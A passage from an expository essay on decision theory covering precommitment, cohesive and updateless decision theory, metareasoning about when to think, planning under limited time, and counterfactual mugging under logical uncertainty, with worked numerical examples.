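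Arntzenius and his co-authors did not blame standard decision theory for this. An agent able to bind itself would settle on some large finite number of pieces, and they argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it brings disaster only to agents that cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates, and suggests rejecting it. The defence might also excuse CDT for leaving agents poorer in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent does badly there only if it cannot bind itself before the forecast.

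Meacham proposed a different rule, called cohesive decision theory, which says that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. In one version, the agent estimates its initial probabilities, finds the plan that is best according to them, and follows that plan in its present situation. The agent can rate plans by their causal effects or by what they would be evidence for, so the rule has both a CDT and an EDT form. It closely resembles UDT, but it doesn't treat the agent as an algorithm that other people can run.

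An agent that follows Meacham's rule does not need to decide early. It can work out on Wednesday what it would have bound itself to do, and resolving on Monday would only do the same computation sooner. The causal version of the rule still has to specify when the imagined binding happens, because an agent that imagines binding itself after the forecast will take both boxes.

### A good plan that is not good to carry out

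Rules of this kind depend on the assumption that if a plan is right to choose, each act in it is right when its turn comes. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021) gives a counterexample based on a case of Arif Ahmed's. It uses a version of CDT in which an agent may choose an option only if it still looks best once she knows she is choosing it. If several options pass this test, she must choose the best of them.

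The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box. She may take one box, take both, or toss a coin to decide. The predictor always foresees her choice but can't foresee how a coin will land. She must then bet on whether the predictor was right before she sees what is in the opaque box. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

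| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" (average) | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" (average) | $125 | $25 |

Suppose the agent has to choose a whole plan at once. If she settled on "one box, bet right", the predictor would foresee it and she would get $125. But she would then be sure that the predictor expected one box, and against that forecast "two boxes, bet wrong" pays $175, so the plan fails the test. Every other plan fails it too, except tossing the coin and betting "wrong", which is worth $75 on average.

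If she makes the choices one at a time, she can't combine taking two boxes with a bet on "wrong", because once she had taken two boxes, she would be sure that the predictor had foreseen it and would bet "right". Taking one box therefore passes the test. She takes one, bets "right" and gets $125. The power to fix both choices together would cost her $50 on average, and Schwarz concludes that she should not use it if she has it. Since she would have declined to bind herself, it is hard to say what it could mean for her to act as she would have bound herself to act.

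Schwarz grants that the case is unusual. The agent does worse with more control because the predictor responds to that control with a worse offer. People who feel that a good plan should be good to carry out are not thinking of such cases. The result also depends on the version of CDT. A more permissive version lets the agent choose any option that passes the test, so she can carry out the plan with the coin.

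A reader of the post described a case in which binding would help. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor predicts which box she will end up with and leaves it empty, puts $100 in the next one, and puts a bill charging her $100 in the one before. Let *x* be her probability that she will keep her first choice. Reasoning causally, she values keeping it at 100*x* − 100 dollars and exchanging it at 100*x* − 60. Exchanging is $40 better whatever *x* is, so she pays $60 and gets an empty box.

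She would never have planned this, because she could have picked the second box at the start for free. If she could bind herself to keep her first choice, she would save $60. Schwarz found the case worrying, at least if the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent will end up acting. So a CDT agent can't assume in general that fixing its later choices will help, and has to consider how the predictor will respond.

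### One commitment for every occasion

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (a post online by the end of July 2026), Schmied suggests that an agent make a single "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, even in situations it has never thought of. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's case in which you are dying of thirst in a desert. A near-perfect predictor will drive you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 once you arrive, when he can no longer make you pay. Someone who has made the great commitment would pay anyway, and so gets the lift.

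The proposal separates two questions that advocates of UDT usually answer together: which choice is rational at the moment of choosing, and how an agent should constrain its later self. Schmied offers the great commitment as an answer to the second question, and it leads to the same choices as functional decision theory, which MacAskill attacked. A person who has made the commitment may even have to take the box with the bomb, but we need only call the commitment rational, not the choice it led to. Schmied presents this as a more palatable way to describe such theories, though not the one he prefers.

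Schmied considers it tautological that everyone should make the commitment, but it is not tautological for a CDT agent. On Monday, such an agent gains by committing to take one box when the prediction is still to come. Committing to take one box when the prediction was made on Sunday would cost it $1,000. It would therefore choose the narrower commitment of Son of CDT, which covers only later predictions. Schmied answers that this hardly matters to humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell which of the two commitments they would make.

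The great commitment would also have to hold after the person who made it discovered, as the gambler does, that nothing binds them to it. Schmied points out that a brain is a physical system whose thoughts affect its later states, and that telling yourself to get up early can make you do it. He considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when their life was at stake.

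If the commitment works, it is a self-modification by the earlier test. A person who on Sunday would have kept her $1,000 after reaching the city would hand it over from Monday on, and all she did in between was make up her mind. She has no contract or edited code to prove that she changed, and her memory of resolving is weak evidence, since Sartre's gambler had that too. The driver's willingness to take her to the city would be much better evidence.

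## When there will be too little time or computation later

Suppose the nurse's colleague catches her on Tuesday a minute before the rota closes. With an hour to think, she would work out that the swap is a bad idea and refuse, but with only a minute she agrees out of politeness. Careful thought would lead her to the same answer whichever day she did it, whereas the causal decision theory (CDT) agent wants to take one box on Monday and both on Wednesday.

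People who say that an agent could work out its decision later may mean only that the answer follows from what the agent will know and want, or they may also mean that the agent will reach the answer before it has to act. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example where the difference matters. A contestant sees a number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. She wins $1,000 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she passes. Anyone could find the answer with enough long division, but many people would pass on all but the simplest numbers. A contestant who learned the number the evening before could do the divisions at home and collect $1,000.

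A later self can also be tired, drunk, or running on a slower machine, and even successful thinking can take a lot of time or computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes two ways game theorists model such limits. Rubinstein reduced agents' payoffs for the computation they used, while Neyman left payoffs unchanged but limited how much agents could compute.

### A model of deciding now or later

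As an illustration, take a simple model with five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the problem arises.
- *r* is the probability that later thinking finishes in time.
- *d* is how much better the right answer is than a quick guess.
- *c* is the cost of thinking the problem through now.
- *c′* is the cost of thinking it through later, which the agent pays only if the problem arises.

Assume that thinking now always finishes, that the agent remembers the answer and uses it, and that an agent that runs out of time makes a quick guess. If a quick guess counts as zero, the two plans have these values:

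```
decide now:     p × d − c
decide later:   p × (r × d − c′)
difference:     p × [(1 − r) × d + c′] − c
```

Deciding now is therefore better when *p*[(1 − *r*)*d* + *c′*] > *c*. The left side is what the agent expects to save by thinking early, which avoids both the loss from running out of time and the effort of thinking later. The table uses *p* = 0.2, *d* = 100 and *c* = *c′* = 5.

| | Later thinking often too slow (*r* = 0.3) | Later thinking always in time (*r* = 1) |
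|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 15 | 15 |
| Decide later | 5 | 19 |
| Gain from deciding now | 10 | −4 |

If later thinking always finishes in time, an agent that decides now gets the same answer but loses 5 for certain, instead of losing 5 only in the one case in five where the problem arises. So early thinking can leave an agent with plenty of time worse off. With these numbers, deciding now is better only if *r* is below 0.8. When *r* is 1, it is better only if the agent would lose more than 25 by thinking later, as a surgeon might if they had to stop and think during an operation.

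The agent can use the inequality to decide when to think, but not whether thinking is worthwhile at all. If *d* were 10 and *r* were 0.3, deciding now would be worth −3 and deciding later would be worth −0.4, so the agent should plan to guess.

The model also applies to the agent that doubted whether its evening calculation about Omega would be correct, and for which wiring itself in the morning was worth $990. If it can reliably do the calculation in the morning and will use the stored answer in the evening, storing the answer is also worth $990, and the agent doesn't need to wire itself.

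### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of when to think and when to act in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and a book published the same year. They treat a computation as an internal action that an agent can choose. At any moment, some outward act looks best, and more thinking may change which one that is. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter of the book, explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the act the agent ends up choosing, minus the loss from the time it takes. A computation that cannot change the choice therefore has no benefit. An ideal agent keeps performing the most valuable computation available until none has positive value, and then acts.

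In the model, once the problem has arisen, thinking it through is worth *rd* − *c′*, which is 25 when *r* is 0.3. Before it has arisen, the agent has to multiply the benefit by the probability that it will need the answer. In *Principles and applications of continual computation*, Horvitz (2001) extends this to many possible problems by multiplying each problem's probability by the value of working on it, then adding up the results to get the value of computing in advance. He is mainly interested in idle time, when *c* is close to zero and an agent loses little by preparing for problems that may never arise.

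One of Horvitz's applications is a program that helps people diagnose faults or illnesses. After it recommends a test, it can use the time before the user reports the result to work out what to recommend next for each possible result. Horvitz proves that, to minimize the expected delay, the program should finish working out its recommendation for the most likely result, then move on to the next most likely, regardless of how long each takes. A second of work on a recommendation saves a second later if that result occurs, so the expected saving in seconds equals the result's probability.

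When some delays are more expensive than others, the program has to multiply each problem's probability by its cost of delay. Suppose one problem has a probability of 0.6 and costs $5 for every minute of delay, while another has a probability of 0.1 and costs $50. A minute of preparation saves $3 on average if spent on the first problem and $5 if spent on the second, so the program should start with the second, even though it is less likely. This rule assumes that the cost rises steadily with the delay. With a strict deadline, a minute of preparation may save nothing unless it brings the remaining work within the limit.

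Incomplete work can still be very valuable. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret worth $1 million and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one try per second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of roughly 35,000 years. Yet the usual way of valuing information treats those digits as worthless, because they reveal nothing about the secret. Preparation can help in the same way if it leaves the later self with a problem small enough to solve.

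These calculations take time as well. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as Russell and Wefald noted. Conitzer (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, analyses an agent that can take only a few steps of thinking or investigation to find out what state the world is in. Choosing the steps well is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, an agent has to estimate *r* and *d* roughly and quickly. Even a short-sighted rule, which picks the computation with the greatest expected immediate benefit, has done better in planning problems than not choosing among computations at all.

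### Leaving a note or tying one's hands

The nurse can memorize Monday's answer or write it on a card. That is enough if she will trust it on Tuesday. But in the last minute before the rota closes, she may think that it's only one shift and that she must have been in a bad mood on Monday. If haste would make her ignore a good answer, she needs a way to bind herself, such as asking the ward manager on Monday to block any swaps in her name.

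A CDT agent would also ignore a note telling it to take one box, however much time it had. But the hurried nurse would agree with her note if she had an hour to think, so if she learned to trust her notes when rushed, she could do without the ward manager.

Binding has a disadvantage that the simple model leaves out, because something may happen between Monday and Tuesday that makes the stored answer wrong. Suppose this has a probability of 0.1, and that Monday's answer would then be worse than a quick guess by 60. An agent with a note drops it when it hears the news, and guesses. An agent that has bound itself has to carry out the old answer. Suppose also that a hasty agent ignores a good note one time in four and guesses instead. With *r* at 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the plans have these values:

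| | Later self trusts the note | Later self ignores a good note one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Think later | 5 | 5 |
| Think now and leave a note | 13 | 8.5 |
| Think now and bind oneself | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The last row doesn't subtract any loss from the binding itself. The hasty agent should accept a loss of up to 3.3 to be bound, while the agent that trusts its notes should refuse the binding even if it involves no loss. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, distinguishes managing oneself from governing oneself. Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully, but the ropes prevent him from governing himself when the Sirens call. Someone who chooses her approach to an evening interview in advance, because she expects to be short of time, still carries it out by her own intention.

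News causes this trouble only because stored answers are crude. A complete policy would never go out of date, because it would have a separate entry for every piece of news. Nobody short of time can fill in all those entries, so the nurse stores "refuse" for many different requests. She can protect herself a little by storing her reason too. If she remembers that she refused because she would be too tired to drive home, she can see at once that an offer of a lift removes that reason. But storing more takes more memory. For Horvitz, the value of keeping a result is the probability of needing it times the difference it would then make, and an agent has to weigh that value against the memory the result takes up.

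A stored answer can be both a memory and a self-modification, as the earlier test shows once each situation includes the time available.

| Request on Tuesday | If she had not thought on Monday | If she remembers Monday's answer |
|---|---|---|
| With an hour to reply | Refuse | Refuse |
| With a minute to reply | Agree | Refuse |

If the colleague always left her an hour, Monday's thinking would be only an early computation. In the second row's case, it is a self-modification, provided she keeps the answer in her head and not on a card.

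A remembered decision can influence someone in two ways. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a man who decides in a park to take up Tai Chi, and a baseball immediately knocks him unconscious. He wakes up with no memory of the decision and no intention to take classes. If he later remembers having decided, but not why, and signs up on that basis, he is treating his past decision like advice from an expert. They consider this unusual. Normally the intention persists and moves the person to act, as when someone decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and walks to the restaurant at noon.

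They use the burrito to criticize Ferrero's conditions for acting on a past decision without deliberating again. At noon the person is probably better placed to choose her lunch, and she might well choose differently if she reconsidered, so two of the conditions probably fail. Yet she does nothing wrong by going to get the burrito, or by reconsidering on the way. That seems right for lunch, where she loses nothing by thinking again. But when time is short, someone who treats her decision as advice rather than as an intention first has to judge whether to trust it, which takes some of the time she was trying to save.

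### Plans that limit later thinking

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that such savings are a large part of the purpose of plans. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best available act at every instant. Real agents take time to think, and the world may change meanwhile in ways that make their assumptions false. *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues) adds that planning itself can use up a substantial part of the time before a tight deadline.

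A plan reduces thinking in two main ways. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, and she can ignore anything that would make her miss it. Bratman and colleagues design an agent with a filter that rejects options incompatible with its plans. The filter has to take much less computation than full deliberation, or it would save nothing. The agent also has an override mechanism that detects problems and opportunities important enough to reopen a plan. An agent gets little benefit from plans if it reopens them at every surprise, but it will miss things that matter if it never does.

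Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and takes a new tube with her.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
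| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, she ended up where she started |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | Uses her own without reconsidering | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, when comparing them is easy | Uses her own without reconsidering | No, she missed a cheap improvement |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, when comparing them would keep her from important work | Uses her own without reconsidering | Yes |

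In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube, though she would have chosen the better one if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against her, because thinking it over and then switching would have been worse than carrying on. They also point out that no design can always reconsider exactly when it should. An agent that reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip the deliberation and switch whenever it was inclined to reconsider. A designer can only choose a sensible balance, because any change that prevents some wasted thinking increases the risk of missed opportunities.

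### Is it irrational not to think again?

A person who sticks to an old plan without rethinking it may do something that a moment's thought would have shown to be wrong. A decision also doesn't seem able to justify itself, because if deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, she could make any act reasonable just by deciding on it. Bratman calls this bootstrapping, and Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, illustrates it with a young smoker who wants to give up soon. She has no reason to forgo this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but she seems to have one if she has resolved to stop today, even though the cigarette would do her equally little harm.

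Holton answers by distinguishing reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He defines a resolution as an intention meant to hold firm against desires the person expects to have later. (This is narrower than a decision without outward backing, since the nurse's decision need not involve temptation.) Such a resolution gives her a strong reason not to reopen the question when those desires prompt her to. Once she reopens it, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may be right to abandon it. He compares her to people whose god punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for them to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division.

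This reply doesn't protect every resolution. Holton's own example is someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, but becomes desperately thirsty after one. Persisting would be stubborn, because the resolution was trivial and the thirst is a good reason to drink. Others doubt that the reply works even for the smoker. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the objection that an intention not to reconsider is just as vulnerable to temptation as the intention it protects. Bruxvoort's *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar worry, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid.

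The smoker's difficulty is temptation, and she may have all morning to think. The nurse's refusal to reconsider is easier to defend, because if she reopens the question with a minute left, she will probably end up guessing. By refusing, she gives up only the chance that a minute's thought would improve on the hour she spent thinking on Monday. Even people with no deadline can reasonably decline to think again. Halpern and Pass discuss Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older staff who already had a plan switched to the new ones much less often than new staff chose them. Someone fairly happy with her plan can rationally decide that comparing all the alternatives isn't worth the effort.

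Sensible ways of saving effort can still lead people badly astray. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, two people with slightly different opinions read the same evidence in the same order. Reading takes effort, so each stops once confident enough. The early evidence supports one view, and the later evidence supports the opposite view more strongly. The person who already leaned towards the first view becomes confident and stops before she reaches the evidence that should have changed her mind, while the other reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion. A person who keeps to old decisions runs the same risk, so she needs something like Rosie's override mechanism to make her reconsider them when the stakes are high.

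If the nurse does look again and disagrees with her earlier decision, she doesn't have to follow her latest opinion automatically. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021), the abstract of a talk, outlines an argument that the disagreement itself may count against the later judgement. She has some reason to distrust a conclusion she reached in a minute when it contradicts one she reached in an hour, unless she has since learned something that would have changed Monday's answer.

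Holton thinks people usually cannot decide, at the time, to leave a resolution alone, because anyone who asks whether to reconsider has already started reconsidering. Keeping a resolution therefore has to be a matter of habit. This makes him doubtful about the toxin puzzle, since nobody faces it often enough to form a habit of drinking the toxin. Instead of a habit, a program needs only an instruction to look for a stored answer before it calculates, and a short list of events that make it recalculate.

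## When later knowledge changes the answer

The hurried nurse would decide as well on Tuesday as she did on Monday if she had more time to think. But extra thinking can also leave an agent worse off because of what it works out, even if its reasoning is correct. Updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't automatically prevent this. An agent that follows UDT uses the probabilities it held before its observations, but the theory in its usual form doesn't require the agent to set aside what it has calculated.

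### A predictor weaker than the agent

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reasons at least as well as the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a variant described by Gary Drescher, "agent simulates predictor", in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. Suppose the predictor can carry out a thousand steps of calculation before it decides whether to fill the opaque box, and the agent can carry out a million before it chooses. The agent knows the predictor's program, so it can run that program and find out what is in the box.

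Whatever the agent finds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor has no time to run the agent for a million steps, but it can read the agent's program and see within a few steps that such an agent always takes both. So it leaves the box empty.

| What the agent does | What the predictor foresees | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the prediction, then picks the better option | Both boxes | $1,000 |
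| Settles on one box, then calculates the prediction | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Settles on one box and never calculates the prediction | One box | $1,000,000 |

The middle row shows that doing the calculation doesn't by itself make an agent lose. That agent knows the million is there, sees that it could take another thousand, and leaves the thousand. The agent in the top row loses because it bases its choice on the result of the calculation. By the earlier test, settling on one box is a self-modification for the top-row agent, because otherwise it would take both.

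A UDT agent has to commit to taking one box before it calculates the prediction, but it can do so after the predictor has made it. While the agent doesn't know what is in the box, it can still treat the prediction as depending on its choice, so it rates taking one box higher. A predictor that read the agent's program a year ago could already foresee that the agent would stop at this point and commit to one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), however, gains by rewriting itself only if it does so before the predictor makes the prediction.

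*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise, building on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent and the predictor both search for formal proofs, using two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

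| Predictor's search | Agent's search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs | The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |

In the upper row, the agent can run the predictor to prove what it does, and then takes both boxes. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will do this. In the lower row, the agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box when it finds such a proof, so the agent concludes that taking one box yields the million.

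A commenter pointed out that the losing agent's axioms do not establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing.

The same weakness can appear in a game against a person. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another of Slepnev's problems, in which a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. An agent that simulates the human and then gives its best reply will write 1 if the human writes 9, so a human who knows this writes 9. If the human knew that the agent had settled on 5 before simulating anyone, the human's best choice would be 5.

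### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009), Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. It announces that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent that would hand over the $100 for an even digit. The policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin, to someone who has not calculated the digit and so gives "odd" a probability of one half, but calculating the digit reduces that probability to zero.

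Omega's task is harder here than with a coin, where it can find out what an agent does on tails by simulating the agent hearing that the coin landed tails. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega wants to know what the agent would do if it were even. If the agent calculates digits for itself, a faithful simulation will discover that the digit is odd. Nesov answers that Omega edits the simulated agent's code, replacing the result of the calculation with "even" and leaving the rest alone.

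One reader asked whether Omega could do the same with the statement that 1 is even, and concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do in that case, because the result depends on how Omega's program carries out the operation. Nesov thought the operation possible in principle but much harder, because knowing that 1 is odd affects so much of an agent's thinking, whereas knowledge of a remote digit comes from a single calculation.

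Another suggestion in the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) was that Omega could go by the shorter of two proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a false premise. The objection was that some digits might have very short proofs of being odd or even, and it seems unfair for an agent to lose money because of that.

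One can avoid these difficulties by having Omega predict what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit is even. Omega can also pick the position in pi at random, so the choice works like a coin toss. The agent still has to decide whether to act on its own calculation.

UDT's instruction to go back to the prior is ambiguous here. The coin could have landed either way, and the prior covers both outcomes. But the 10,000th digit could never have been odd, and the agent gave "odd" a probability of one half only because it hadn't finished the calculation. Strictly speaking, no consistent set of probabilities can make the axioms of arithmetic certain and leave the digit at one half. So "the prior" has to mean what the agent believed at some earlier stage of its calculations, and one has to say which stage. Just before the agent worked out the digit, it gave "odd" a probability of one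 half. Much earlier, it might not have had any sensible opinion about digits.

Sometimes the agent has no obvious earlier state of knowledge to go back to. In *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, Omega's decision depends on the first digit of an enormous power of two, and the agent has known all along that this digit is 2. The first digits of powers of two are even about 39 per cent of the time, while digits of pi seem to be even about half the time. The probability the agent should use therefore depends on what other numbers it thinks Omega might have chosen.

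Slepnev gives an argument for paying even when one knows the digit. In his example, a program has to write a successor to deal with Omega. The program can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The program only has to specify whether the successor pays, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the program accepts this bet, it writes a successor that pays regardless of what it calculates. An agent that would write such a successor seems to have no consistent reason to refuse to pay when it meets Omega itself. Yet Slepnev admits that the successor's position looks like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

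A commenter resisted the conclusion by distinguishing a calculation from a coin toss. An agent learns from a coin toss which of several possible worlds it is in, but it can learn from a calculation which worlds were possible in the first place. After the calculation, the agent has reason to think its original rating of the policies was wrong, and the commenter was inclined to say it should not pay. This seems a fair reason to refuse once the agent knows the digit, but it doesn't apply to a program that hasn't calculated it yet. Before calculating, an agent that accepts the commenter's view would still want to bind itself to pay, just as a CDT agent would before the coin toss.

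### A short calculation that controls a long one

Demski offered a way to handle both problems in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). He starts from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Let *n* be the length of the full run and *f*(*n*) the length of a much shorter one. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, for example, a full run of a million steps goes with a short run of about 20.

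```
policy = the best program, as rated by the beliefs after f(n) steps
action = policy(beliefs after n steps)
```

The agent uses its early beliefs to choose a program, then gives that program its later beliefs and does whatever the program returns. The program might be "do what the later beliefs favour", "take one box whatever they are", or something more complicated. The later beliefs therefore play the part that observations play in UDT, because the agent decides beforehand how it will respond to them.

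In the problem with the weaker predictor, suppose the predictor runs for *g*(*n*) steps, where *g*(*n*) is less than *n* but well above *f*(*n*). It can then repeat the agent's short run and see which policy the agent chose. The agent can recognize this during the short run, so it picks a policy of taking one box whatever the long run shows about the contents. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent, the agent gets $1,000,040 on average.

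Policy selection also pays Omega when the problem depends on a digit of pi, as long as the short run is too short to calculate that digit. For digits that are easier to calculate, the short run has to be shorter.

In another of Demski's cases, a creator ran an agent only after reading its code and predicting that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that notices that it already exists sees no point in planting them, so its creator would not have run it. An agent that uses policy selection plants the flowers if the short run ends before the agent can infer that it exists. If the agent begins with sensory data or axioms about itself, it may be able to infer this even in the shortest run.

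The method therefore depends on *f*. If the short run is too long, the agent has already calculated the digit, and if it is too short, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs that are close to nonsense. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it provides no rule for finding a good length. His results apply only as *n* grows without limit, and a slowly growing *f* makes the agent take longer to reach a sensible policy.

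Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied in a comment on the post that extra layers give more protection from harmful knowledge but also lead to more silly decisions based on very early beliefs. An agent can know which information to use only if it has already thought about that information, and so has updated on it, or if it started with the right prior by luck.

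No choice of *f* seems to help with Troll Bridge, a problem in which an agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing. The agent sometimes picks a policy at random in order to learn, and if it crosses on one of those occasions, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. If the agent could prove that crossing yields nothing, it would cross only at random, and those crossings would yield nothing. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this conditional can prove the claim itself. Once it does, it stays on its side except when it picks a policy at random. A shorter run only delays the discovery of the proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski, who had only sketched it, agreed that it needed more checking.

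An agent that uses policy selection doesn't have to choose its policy on a particular date. It could calculate the digit on Monday, return to its starting state on Wednesday, and repeat the 20 steps to get the same policy. For this agent, choosing early only means doing the computation sooner. But an agent that always acts on its latest beliefs would have to modify itself to store the short run's policy and stick to it. Limiting which beliefs may influence the choice keeps later knowledge from changing the policy, and an agent built to do this can do it at any time.

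### Using what one learns

Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and staying updateless. An agent that works out a digit of pi and lets the result guide its choices can do better wherever the digit matters. But it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found the opposite result, so it loses Omega's $10,000. An agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the facts have already influenced the agent, and if it doesn't, the agent might as well have decided beforehand.

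Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognize updateless reasoning in this picture of an agent that fears information. In his view, an updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent takes a loss to punish it specifically for knowing something. For example, its policy might be to pay Omega regardless of the digit, but to calculate the digit when a bookmaker offers a bet on it. It can then win the bet and still pay Omega.

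Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had exaggerated their fear of information for illustration. He saw the difficulty in choosing the policy, because an agent has to decide in advance which of its choices may depend on which facts, and a poor prior can make it decide badly. Agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash, which can set off a race to commit first.

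Demski and colleagues give an example in which UDT uses evidence only some of the time. Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega decides whether to pay $100 based on whether the agent would have given up the $10. The coin is biased, and the agent initially considers every degree of bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. Let *h* be the probability of heads given those tosses.

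In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after the same demonstration tosses. Paying is then worth 100(1 − *h*) − 10*h* dollars on average, so the agent should pay if *h* is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above.

In Version B, Omega considers every series of tosses the agent might have seen and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of giving up the $10. Deciding to give up the $10 after one series now raises the chance of getting $100 whenever the final toss is tails, whichever series the agent saw. Averaged over all biases, the probability of tails is one half. Giving up the $10 after a given series is therefore worth 50 − 10*h* dollars for each time that series occurs, which is always positive.

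| Demonstration tosses | *h* | Value of paying in Version A | Value of paying in Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |
| 5 heads and 5 tails | 1/2 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 10 tails | 1/12 | $90.83 | $49.17 |

After ten heads in a row, a UDT agent refuses in Version A and pays in Version B, although it has seen the same tosses and has the same prior. It acts on the tosses only when Omega's prediction takes them into account. As in Dai's urn example, UDT acts on what it has learned when its response makes no difference to the other cases. The bookmaker's bet on a digit of pi meets this condition, since he doesn't care what the agent would have bet if the digit had been different, but Omega's offer does not.

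This supports Yudkowsky's description of updateless agents, but the example relies on a sensible prior. The agent starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, and it understands what it can learn about the coin from demonstration tosses.

### How far back to go

According to Demski and colleagues, the beliefs of an agent that has barely begun to calculate are basically arbitrary. Suppose that after a few steps an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to 91 being prime and expects to learn nothing about this from division. Under those beliefs, a policy of betting $100 at even odds that 91 is prime, whatever the division shows, has an expected value of $80. The agent follows this policy, so it makes the bet even after finding that 91 is 7 × 13, and loses $100.

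Demski's reply to MacAskill about sandwiches doesn't help this agent. It works only if you expected, before tasting, that tasting would be informative, and this agent has no such confidence in its own arithmetic.

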